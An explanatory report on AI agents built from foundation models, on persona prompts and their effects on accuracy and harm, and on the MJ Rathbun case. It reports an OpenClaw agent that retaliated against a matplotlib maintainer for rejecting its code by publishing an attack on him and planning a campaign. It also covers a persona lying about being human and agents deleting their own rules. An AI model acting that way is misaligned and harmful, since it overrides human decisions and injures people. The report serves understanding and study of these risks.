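# Harms of AI agents assembled from foundation models, and the risks of cheap persona-based agents

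## How an agent is assembled from a foundation model

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions as well as producing text. It may search a database, send an email or pay out money, receive the result, and then act again. Most people who build an agent don't train a model for it but start from a foundation model, a large model that a company has trained on broad data and that others can build on. They then add their own instructions, documents and software. Almost all of the 30 prominent agents in the AI Agent Index (2025), a public catalogue, depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. An airline's booking assistant and a teenager's homework tutor may therefore contain the same model. If one of them causes harm, the fault may lie in the model, in something added to it, or in a combination that nobody tested before release.

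Take an invented case, a small kitchenware shop whose owner is tired of answering refund emails. The owner writes five sentences:

> You are Robin, a refund adviser at Hartwell Kitchenware. You are warm, patient and brief. You have fifteen years of experience in customer service. You help customers who want their money back. You are fair to the customer and to the shop.

The owner adds the shop's one-page refund policy to these. Under the policy, customers get their money back for goods that arrive damaged if they report the damage within 30 days of delivery, and a member of staff has to approve any refund above £100. Finally, the owner gives the refund helper two tools, one that looks up an order's details and one that pays a refund.

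### The parts and what they change

The underlying model is the foundation model without these additions. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed, and it computes a continuation of whatever text it receives. After the broad training, the company trains the model further to reply as a helpful, cautious assistant. People meet this default character when nobody has set another persona. Part of the character is refusing requests that the model classes as harmful. The shop's owner gets all of this with the model, without having to build any of it.

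The software places Robin's five sentences in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message and that the user usually cannot see. The part that tells the model who it is (name, role, character, expertise or opinions) is called the persona prompt. Robin's fifteen years in customer service are made up, and writing them down gave the model no experience. Whether such a line improves the answers has to be tested by experiment.

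The refund policy gives the model information it lacked. Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages and adding them to the model's input before it answers. If the policy is a single page, the software can insert all of it every time. If a firm had ten thousand pages, its software would search them and insert the few passages that match the question.

A model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so an agent remembers a customer only if its software saves notes and puts them back into the model's input later. The refund helper has no memory, so a customer who returns the next day has to start again.

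A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model can request. The model receives a description that gives the tool's name, a sentence or two about what it does, and the arguments it takes. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message and count as input like any other text. The model does not see the code behind the description, so its input would look the same whether the guide's sample tool for refunding lost orders paid real money or wrote a line in a test log.

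Permissions determine which accounts, which files and how much money the tools can reach. The difference between permissions and instructions matters a good deal for safety, as the shop's £100 limit shows. If the limit is only stated in the policy, it holds only as long as the model follows it, but if the owner writes it into the refund function, no output from the model can get past it. Similarly, OpenAI advises developers that when the software already has an order number because the customer picked the order from a menu, the code should pass the number along instead of having the model fill it in.

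The owner could also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as several hundred old refund emails with good replies. Of these additions, only fine-tuning changes the weights. The prompts, the policy, any saved notes and the tool descriptions change what the model sees, and permissions change what its output can do. If the owner deletes Robin's five sentences, the provider's model is back exactly as it was. Fine-tuning can't be undone by deleting text, and it may also change the model's replies in conversations unrelated to refunds.

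### One step of the loop

A loop turns these parts into an agent. It runs in the harness, the prompts and software around the model that determine what the model sees, which tools it can call and when it stops. For example, when a customer writes that the teapot in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund, the harness sends the model a single text containing the persona, the policy, the descriptions of the two tools and the customer's message.

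At this point the model outputs a request for a tool, which the customer doesn't see. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out the request's fixed form, which consists of an identifier, the name of the tool and the input for it. Here the name is `look_up_order` and the input is 4417. Nothing has happened yet in the shop's systems, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The harness reads the name, runs the matching database query and gets back a record of one £38 teapot, delivered twelve days ago and not refunded so far.

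The harness then sends the model a second text, which contains everything in the first plus the model's request and the database record. The model outputs a request for `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount, £38. The harness calls the payment service, and the money leaves the shop's account. The harness then sends a third text with the confirmation added, and the model returns a sentence telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The loop ends because this output contains no tool request. It can also end when the output reaches a length limit or the model refuses.

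The refund took three calls to the model and two actions by the software, and the input to each call after the first included the results of the earlier steps. If the look-up had returned the wrong order, the error would have stayed in the input for every later step. If the model had written 380 instead of 38, the payment service would have received 380, unless the owner had put a check in the code.

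### Provider, builder, operator and user

The provider is the company that supplies the model. The builder assembles the agent, the operator runs it, and the user talks to it. At the kitchenware shop, the owner is both builder and operator, and the users are customers. If the owner had paid a freelancer to write the prompt and connect the tools, the freelancer would be the builder, and might never hear how the agent performed. Someone who sets up a personal assistant at home is builder, operator and user.

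These parties shape the agent at different points. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of six agents with email accounts and control of their own machines, divides the influence in two. The provider acts through training and constraints on the model service. The person who configures and administers the agent, whom the paper calls the "owner", acts through instruction files, tool permissions and deployment settings. Everyone else is a "non-owner", including the shop's customers and any stranger whose email reaches an agent's inbox.

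### Building in plain English

Somebody has to write the code for the loop, the tool functions and the permission checks. Since late 2023 companies have offered more and more of that code ready-made, leaving the builder to write the plain-English part. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI launched custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT for a particular purpose. A paying subscriber could make one by giving it instructions, uploading reference files and choosing abilities such as web search or data analysis. OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPTs* (2023) that "No coding is required", though builders who could program were also able to connect a GPT to outside services such as an email inbox or online orders. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Exploring GPTs* (2023) that he at first took them for "ChatGPT in a trench coat", meaning the standard GPT-4 with some prompts written in advance. After more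 use he saw glimpses of something more in the way the features combined.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create them, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date. It lists plugins, which also bundle instructions, files and connected apps, as the replacement. Two features of custom GPTs matter for responsibility. Builders could not read the conversations users had with their GPTs, so they would not see a bad answer unless a user reported it. And when OpenAI retired a model, it automatically moved the GPTs that ran on it to a similar current one, so the underlying model could change without any action by the builder.

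Microsoft, Salesforce, Zapier, n8n and others offer comparable products for businesses, and OpenAI added its workspace agents in April 2026. With OpenAI's product, the model does a fair share of the assembly. An employee describes a recurring task or uploads a file, and ChatGPT defines the steps, connects the tools and tests the result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*.

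OpenClaw, an open-source program, brought the method to people's own computers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it under another name in November 2025, and it drew a large following early in 2026. The user picks a model from any of several providers, and OpenClaw connects it to chat apps, a memory, a scheduler and the computer's tools. Shapira and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent on a personal machine can by default access all local files, credentials and services. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a handful of text configuration files give the model its identity, memory and abilities without any hard-coding.

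The persona goes into a file named SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises users to keep the file short, fill it with tone, opinions, humour and boundaries, and put operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md. The guide also includes a paragraph to paste into the chat, which instructs the agent to rewrite its own SOUL.md, take strong opinions and delete every rule that sounds corporate. The agent might well delete a rule such as "check with a colleague before promising money" on those grounds. The division between voice and rules is only a filing convention. Shapira and colleagues report that OpenClaw inserts both files into the model's input on every turn and that the agent can edit both.

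Configuring an agent was still difficult in early 2026, even in plain English. Shapira and colleagues call it "a messy, failure-prone process" in which their agents often got stuck and people had to install missing software by hand. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature starts the loop every 30 minutes by default, without a message from anyone, so that an agent can work through a checklist by itself. The agents in the study rarely used it and mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions, though bugs in the scheduler may have been partly responsible. Setup has probably become easier since then. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, has a new installation process and changes to memory, security and skills (installable packages of instructions), according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

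### How professional teams use the parts

Much of what outsiders know about working agents in companies comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The main analysis uses the 86 survey respondents who had a system in production or in a pilot.

The study's best-known percentages come from samples of quite different sizes. In the interviews, 14 of 20 teams (70%) relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model. Of the other six, five fine-tuned on example answers, three of them only for certain clients, and the sixth used a model trained by trial and reward. The survey drew 60 answers about how long agents run before a person intervenes; 68% of agents run at most ten steps, and 47% run fewer than five. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation. Of these,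 74% relied on human checking, the most common method, and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside the human check.

These agents are built much like the refund helper. Just over half have prompts of under 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is less than a page. But their builders restrict them much more than the refund helper, which issues kitchenware refunds below £100 without human review. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team let its agent write bug reports for engineers but gave it no way to change the live system, and another limited its agent to what the employee using it had permission to see. The teams told Pan and colleagues that they relied mostly on such limits for security and that they put correctness first. Reliability was still their main difficulty, and 15 of the 20 had no fixed set of test tasks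 with known answers.

Hobbyists who make a custom GPT or paste a persona into OpenClaw are nearly absent from these figures. The researchers recruited survey respondents through a Berkeley summit, an industry meetup, an online course and professional networks, and began their interviews with large technology companies that they already knew. The course may have reached some hobbyists, but the restriction to systems in production or in a pilot will have excluded most of them. Hobbyists typically produce a low-effort agent, which combines an off-the-shelf model with a short prompt and gets little or no testing as a finished product. They probably fine-tune even less than the professionals and check much less, but these data cannot confirm it. Pan and colleagues also caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

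Among commercial products, too, the restraint may be less common than the 68% suggests. The AI Agent Index grades autonomy on a scale up to level 5. On business platforms, users set up their agents at level 1 or 2, but the agents often run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, triggered by events with no person involved. Both findings can be right, since the index describes what prominent products allow, while Pan's respondents report their own practice.

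### Kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is error. Robin tells a customer with a cracked teapot that the deadline has passed when it has not, or refunds the wrong order. A second harm is harmful help, where the agent competently does something it should have declined to do, such as giving a user good advice on how to make an undamaged pan look as if it broke in the post. A third is deception about identity. When a customer asks whether Robin is a real person, Robin says yes, in keeping with its persona's fifteen years of experience.

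An agent can harm people who never chose to deal with it. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of the deployed agents in their survey retrieve confidential data, and the refund helper does so every time it looks up an order. If a customer types in a neighbour's order number and the owner's code has no check to prevent this, the record it returns may include the neighbour's name, address and purchases.

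## What a persona prompt does to competence

Robin's fifteen years in customer service are invented, but mentioning them in the prompt can still change the refund emails, because the model's output depends on the preceding text. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Adding "You are warm, patient and brief" to the prompt makes the model more likely to offer a short apology to a customer with a cracked teapot and less likely to offer a numbered list of options.

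A line about warmth has an obvious effect on tone, but the effect of claiming fifteen years' experience is harder to guess. In the model's training text, experienced advisers probably wrote better replies than beginners, so the claim might make correct replies more likely. Or it might only make replies sound experienced, for example by adding a confident remark about how these cases usually go.

### The persona selection model

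In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain where a model's characters come from. They don't claim the idea is new, since other writers had proposed versions from 2022 on. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. One of their examples is a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. Predicting the next sentence well requires some model of what David wants. Over many such documents, the model learns to simulate many characters, or personas. On this account, post-training, the later training on conversations, refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. Users then talk to something like a character in a story that the model is generating.

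On this account, training the Assistant on an example reply should make it more like the sort of character who would write that reply. This fits a result that surprised many researchers. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This wider change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but writing it on request is consistent with a helpful character.

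In an experiment that bears more directly on persona prompts, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. The name in the prompt was enough to bring out behaviour that the training text had attached to it.

Two later studies add some support. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on stories took on the behaviour of whichever character most resembled an assistant, and this also happened when a system prompt gave the model a persona. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), researchers could read emotional content from a model's internal activity as accurately before post-training as after, which suggests that post-training works with representations the model already has.

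Some behaviour fits the account badly. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake that a human-like character who knows advanced mathematics would be unlikely to make. Marks and colleagues answer that the model is trying to portray a competent character and failing, like an author who doesn't know what the character should know. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, since almost any strange output could count as a poor portrayal.

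Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between asking for a probability puzzle (heads) and asking for help poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of this test, the same model before post-training was usually close to even. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's, so a strict division between a neutral simulator and its characters looks too simple. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and think that much heavier post-training could weaken it. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further and calls persona theory an incomplete model of even current AI behavior.

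### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the models' activations, the numbers each layer produces as a model processes text, separately for answers that kept to the role and for the model's default behaviour. Subtracting the role average from the default average gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how close the current output is to the default character.

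Lu and colleagues separately computed the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, and it largely agreed with the axis. This suggests that the axis is not just a product of the subtraction used to compute it. In all three models, figures such as bards or tricksters were at one end of this direction, and evaluators, analysts or consultants were at the other, near the default character.

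They then changed Qwen's activations directly. Given a prompt such as "You are a debugger", Qwen normally replied that it was a language model. When they pushed the activations away from the Assistant along the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Robin's prompt is a written instruction to do much the same thing.

The axis seems to exist before assistant training. When the team pushed the pre-trained versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 towards the Assistant end, the models became more likely to describe themselves in terms of helping professions such as therapist or consultant. This agrees with the persona selection model, although the tested models are mid-sized and open, and the largest commercial ones may differ.

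This suggests that personas differ a good deal in how far they move a model from its default character. A refund adviser presumably moves it less than a pirate does. A model can also drift without a persona prompt. In simulated conversations, it stayed near the default while helping with code but moved away when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed it about its own nature. Harmful answers were more common further from the default. Keeping the model's activations within a normal range cut harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

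A new persona probably doesn't completely replace the default character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) broke activations into smaller interpretable features and found that a feature linked to being a language model was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples across four other personas. If so, Robin would be the Assistant with another character partly laid over it. None of this work shows whether Robin's answers are more often right.

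### Does "you are an expert" make a model more expert?

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested persona prompts on six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used twelve personas, eight of them experts in fields such as mathematics or writing and four defined by behaviour, such as a safety monitor. Each persona came in three lengths, from a short sentence such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens.

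On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, where another model grades written answers from 1 to 10, the matching expert persona lowered scores by 0.65 points in coding and 0.10 in mathematics. It raised scores by 0.65 in extracting information from documents and 0.60 in science and engineering. Measures of alignment, meaning how well a model conforms to what developers and users want, also improved. The long safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attack prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%.

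Hu and colleagues propose that the two groups of tasks draw on different stages of training. Models acquire facts in pre-training, and learn tone, format and refusal in post-training. A persona is another instruction, so it helps with the second group of tasks, but it may disturb recall by pushing the model into an instruction-following mode. In one example, a model without a persona correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When given the persona of a mathematician whose listed values included "accuracy", it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one.

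The team then built PRISM, an add-on that learns persona-like behaviour and switches on only for suitable requests. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it switched on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at its original level. These results fit the claim that a persona's value depends on the task, but they don't test the proposed mechanism. The team also seem to have sorted the tasks partly after seeing the results. Science questions require recalled facts too, yet their scores rose, which Hu and colleagues attribute to better formatting.

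The coding result is weak because it rests on ten questions and the Qwen model's two scores, 7.40 with a margin of about 0.6 and 6.75 with a margin of about 1.0, have overlapping ranges. The MMLU result rests on far more questions but may reflect a measurement problem. Under its assigned persona, a generic helpful assistant, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% in the social sciences, below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. A model that has trouble recalling facts should still do about as well as guessing, and probably better. The test compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, without letting it write an answer, so the persona may have disrupted its choice of letter more than its knowledge.

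Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, had models write out their answers and found a milder effect. They tested nine open models of up to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B benefited most, improving on 37% of tasks when the persona named a fairly specific field for each question. Gemma 2 27B got significantly worse on 22% of tasks when the field was very narrow. An expert persona therefore usually does little, and it is hard to predict when it will hurt.

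They also tried details that should not matter, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or a favourite colour. Some of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. That figure may exaggerate the effect, because their measure takes the worst result from twelve names or six colours, which would look bad even if the differences were random. But irrelevant details also lowered performance in a separate statistical model that did not pick out the worst case. Larger models were no more robust, and instructing models to ignore irrelevant details helped only those with 70 billion parameters or more.

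### Longer answers and missed instructions

Much of what people want from an expert persona is a better written answer, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini and had another model grade the replies out of five. A simple "You are an expert economist", or the equivalent for another field, raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy stayed at 4.05. More closely matched roles gained more depth and lost more clarity. Overall, they did slightly better on requests for advice and worse when the user wanted something explained.

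The best evidence on recent models comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues' *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026). They collected real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role, and made a second version of each without the role. Both versions had the same checkable constraints, such as writing exactly eight sentences or ending on a fixed phrase. A simulated user then continued the conversation for up to five turns. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

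With a persona prompt, expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen3.5 models, by 10.5 in Gemini and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4. It barely moved in Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude's answers became slightly less complete as procedures. A Qwen model did the main grading and might have favoured its own family, but judges from three other companies also found gains in depth. In one example, a user wanted a program to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" changed a generic reply into one that warned against giving too much fluid to patients with brain injuries.

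Giving the models a role made them worse at following instructions exactly. The share of prompts on which a model met every constraint fell in all eight models, by 17 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 30 in Llama. Ordinary software checked the constraints, so a judge's taste cannot explain the drop, and longer answers did not account for it either. Scores ranged from 75% to 89% without a role, but were all between 52% and 60% with one. It is a little strange that such different models scored so similarly with a role. Something about the role versions of the prompts may have made certain constraints hard for any model.

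This complicates Hu and colleagues' explanation, since a persona that strengthens instruction-following should not make a model miss more instructions. The two studies may measure different things. A grader on MT-Bench rewards a professional email with a subject line and numbered points, whereas Ji and colleagues count sentences. A persona could easily improve results on the first measure and harm them on the second. For the refund helper, exact compliance probably matters more than a professional manner, given the 30-day deadline and the £100 limit. But Ji and colleagues put the roles in the user's message, so the loss could be larger or smaller for a persona in the system prompt.

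Personas also encouraged invented detail. In 321 replies from the largest Qwen model that contained unsupported specifics, Ji and colleagues found that about a third of these failures were statistics and a quarter were named people or institutions. The increase in invented detail across models was small and disappeared after they adjusted for length. An expert persona seems to produce more unsupported claims mainly because it produces more text, though the cause makes little difference to a customer who acts on one of them.

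### Irrelevant personas in agents that act

Studies of chat models in 2023 and 2024, chiefly *Bias Runs Deep* by Gupta and colleagues, raised the question of whether a persona's identity affects a model's work. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) extended the question to agents, where a small change in an early step can alter everything that follows. They assigned 23 personas unrelated to the tasks to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B: three genders, six racial or geographic origins, six religions and eight occupations. The agents did simulated household chores, shopped online, played a card game, ran commands on a computer and queried a database.

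The card game produced the largest changes. The table gives the scores for the racial and geographic personas.

| Model | No persona | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 59.1 ("from America") | 70.9 ("Black") |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 45.0 ("from Africa") | 77.0 ("White") |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 37.9 ("White") | 57.9 ("Asian") |

DeepSeek's fall of 26.2 points was the largest in the study. Scores on computer commands and database queries mostly stayed within 2 to 5 points of the baseline, and shopping scores within 3. Some scores rose, such as DeepSeek's completion rate on household tasks, which was 86% without a persona and 92% as "Black" or "Asian". Religion also had mixed effects. A Christian persona lowered DeepSeek's card-game score to 48.5 but slightly improved GPT-4o-mini's.

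Cao and colleagues see human stereotypes in some of these shifts, such as GPT-4o-mini scoring lower on household tasks as a man and higher as a woman, but the differences are too small to support that interpretation. The household scores differ in steps of 2.0, which implies about 50 tasks. If so, the model completed 26 without a persona, 23 as a man, 28 as a woman and 29 as a non-binary person. With 50 tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error of a single score is about 7 points, larger than most of the household changes in the study. Using the same tasks each time makes the comparisons somewhat more precise, but Cao and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs.

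Chance is a less convincing explanation for the card game, where 17 of the 18 scores for racial and geographic personas were below the baseline. However, the six scores for each model share one baseline, so an unusually good baseline run would make all six look worse. The experiment also didn't control for the extra text that came with each persona, a short opening exchange in which the user assigned the role and the assistant agreed to help. The baseline left out the whole exchange, so some of the drop may come from the extra text rather than from race or origin. The order of the identities gives little support to the idea that the models share a stereotype, since "White" was DeepSeek's best persona in the table and Qwen's worst.

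This leaves fairly good evidence that an irrelevant opening can disrupt an agent in some tasks, but weak evidence about which identities do so. All three models are also out of date. A repeat on current agents would need a neutral opening exchange and several runs per persona. Until someone runs one, the 26-point fall is a good reason to test an agent with and without its persona, but a poor estimate of how much the persona will lower its performance.

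A newer benchmark, *PersonaCUABench* (2026), varies the user's persona instead of the agent's. Nine computer-use agents completed an average of 68.9% of the work with the original instructions, 50.4% with simulated expert users, and 40.2% with simulated senior users. Even if an owner removes every unnecessary line from Robin's prompt, customers will still describe the same cracked teapot in very different ways.

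## What a persona prompt does to conduct

In Hu and colleagues' tests, a safety-monitor persona made a model refuse more attack prompts. Other personas make a model less careful. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that assigning ChatGPT a persona made its output more toxic. Providers have trained their models a good deal since then, and some recent research looks at harder cases, in which the request is not openly malicious and the persona may be reasonable.

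### Staying in character and staying safe

Suppose a teacher prompts a model to act as a debating partner with traditional religious convictions, and a student in the class asks it to argue against same-sex marriage. If the model refuses or argues in favour, it fails as a debating partner. It also fails if it plays the part so thoroughly that it starts to demean gay people. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) use much the same example in *When Personas Become Harmful* and try to measure both kinds of failure.

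A judging model gave each reply two scores between 0 and 1. Faithfulness is how well the reply represents the persona's values. Harmfulness is how far it violates principles drawn from UNESCO's work on global citizenship, such as human rights and respect for diversity. A model can therefore oppose same-sex marriage in character without scoring high on harmfulness, as long as it doesn't insult gay people.

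Shen and colleagues collected about 11,700 topics from a debate site and from news reports, and paired each with two personas holding opposite values. An automated process then revised the topics and personas over several rounds to find a combination that would draw a harmful reply from GPT-4o mini. It succeeded for 47% of the debate topics and 55% of the news events. Because the process was designed to produce harmful replies, these figures greatly overstate the risk from an ordinary persona. The researchers describe the harm as coming from legitimate personas, but that seems to fit the original personas better than some of the revised ones, one of which commands a paramilitary group and regards dissent as sedition.

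The harm scores look fairly sound. Three people checked a sample of 60 replies and agreed with the judging model on 93% of those it had marked harmful. They also found harm in 24% of the persona-based replies that the model had not marked harmful, so it may be too lenient.

Shen and colleagues then ran five small open models on the harmful personas. They fine-tuned each model on replies rewritten to keep the persona's position and remove the harm.

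| Model | Harmfulness, no persona | Harmfulness, persona | Harmfulness, fine-tuned | Faithfulness, persona | Faithfulness, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.369 | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.078 | 0.647 | 0.394 | 0.816 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.251 | 0.789 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.035 | 0.420 | 0.268 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.026 | 0.616 | 0.245 | 0.842 | 0.635 |

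Fine-tuning lowered harmfulness scores by 0.152 (Qwen3 8B) to 0.371 (Qwen3 14B), but every model still scored well above its level without a persona. Qwen3 14B, which improved most, also lost the most faithfulness, while Qwen3 8B improved least and lost none. Five models are too few to prove much, but some trade-off seems unavoidable with these personas, because a faithful reply from the paramilitary commander is extreme and no model could score perfectly on both measures.

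Shen and colleagues also trained versions with two settings, one for safety and one for adherence to the persona, each from 1 to 5. The settings mostly worked as labelled, although the safety setting had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The teacher could turn both up, but somebody else could turn safety down. Shen and colleagues reply that the result would be no worse than the original model playing the same persona, which is limited reassurance because the original models scored around 0.6 for harmfulness.

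### How long a persona lasts

A single reply doesn't show whether a persona persists through a long conversation. For *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) prepared 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every script once with no persona, once with a sarcastic persona, and once with a cold persona meant to be helpful but distant. A judging model calibrated on human ratings scored the 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

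Both personas worked at first. Over the first 33 turns, the sarcastic persona scored 3.4 to 4.6 points higher than the default for inappropriate communication, and the cold one scored 2.6 to 3.2 points lower for empathic language. By the end, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini had lost most of their sarcasm. Their inappropriateness scores had fallen by about 3 points, while Gemini's had fallen by only 0.15. The cold persona faded somewhat in all three models, with empathic language scores rising by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

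Reani and colleagues think the providers' training makes models return to their default manner. They welcome this for sarcasm, but for the cold persona they see it as a limit on users' control, since someone asking about an illness may have good reasons to prefer a machine that doesn't sound like a friend. Another explanation is possible because the user messages were fixed in advance. The simulated user never reacted to an insult, and a long run of ordinary messages may itself make a sarcastic reply less likely.

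Lu and colleagues found that when users disclosed distress, models drifted the opposite way, away from the default character. This is compatible with Reani's finding, because Lu's models started at the default and Reani's personas started some distance from it. In both cases, a builder who tests an agent for ten turns learns little about its manner at turn 90.

Reani and colleagues separately tested a fourth persona, instructed to be unethical and psychologically harmful. In all 100 trials with each system, DeepSeek's service returned a block or an error, GPT-4o mini refused or overrode the persona, and Gemini complied. All three models are now old, and the uniform results may mainly show that each system responds consistently to one prompt. The DeepSeek block may also come from the hosting service rather than the model, in which case it would disappear when someone ran the open weights on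 their own machine. Still, a builder who kept this persona and changed only the underlying model could have gone from complete refusal to complete compliance.

### When the setting outweighs the persona

How a task is described may influence an agent's actions more than its persona does. To separate the two effects, *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) uses three games with nearly the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. In each game, the agent goes through four stages and can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. The study ran ten personas on three models, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

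The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the crime game, roughly as people do in stories of each kind. These habits often did not help them succeed, and in two of the three models, talking more in the medical game went with a lower success rate. The computer game had five characters to talk to and the others had seven, but that difference can hardly explain why talking made up 6% of actions in the computer game and 29% in the medical one.

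Within a single game, the persona could strongly affect the outcome. Llama 3.1 70B's success rate in the medical game ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. These effects rarely carried over to other games, and those that did tended to come from personas whose wording pointed to a definite action. Agents given a persona that "strongly prefers learning through conversation" talked more than average in every game. When Wang and colleagues rewrote that persona in abstract language about "dialogic sense-making", its consistency across the games, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

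Wang and colleagues measured which actions agents chose in games, using personas that described learning styles, so the results don't show that a story can override a persona's morals. They do give a reason to doubt vague lines in a persona prompt. "You are fair to the customer and to the shop" may guide the refund helper less than an instruction to check the delivery date before replying. The results also suggest that a persona that behaved well in one job needs to be tested again in the next.

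### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Because coding agents had been sending the project a surge of poor contributions, the maintainers required a human who could show that they understood any new code, as Shambaugh explains in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

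In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026) reports that the task was labeled "Good first issue" and that the account's profile was full of crustacean emoji, a common sign of an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh closed the request, saying the issue was for human contributors.

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) is the agent's own log of what it did next. The agent had measured a 36% drop in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. It searched Shambaugh's record, found at least seven accepted speed improvements, including one of 25%, and called the rejection hypocrisy. It then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name and linked to it under the closed request. The agent attributed the rejection to "ego and insecurity", but none of the research listed in the log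 supports that. Its planned next steps included watching for Shambaugh's response, possibly appealing to other maintainers, and documenting future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

Shambaugh reconstructed the timing from public GitHub data in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. An apology followed within the same period, but the attack stayed online. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he knew how such agents worked and could spend hours that day writing a reply. He thinks the reply has protected his reputation for now, and he expects most later targets to be less prepared.

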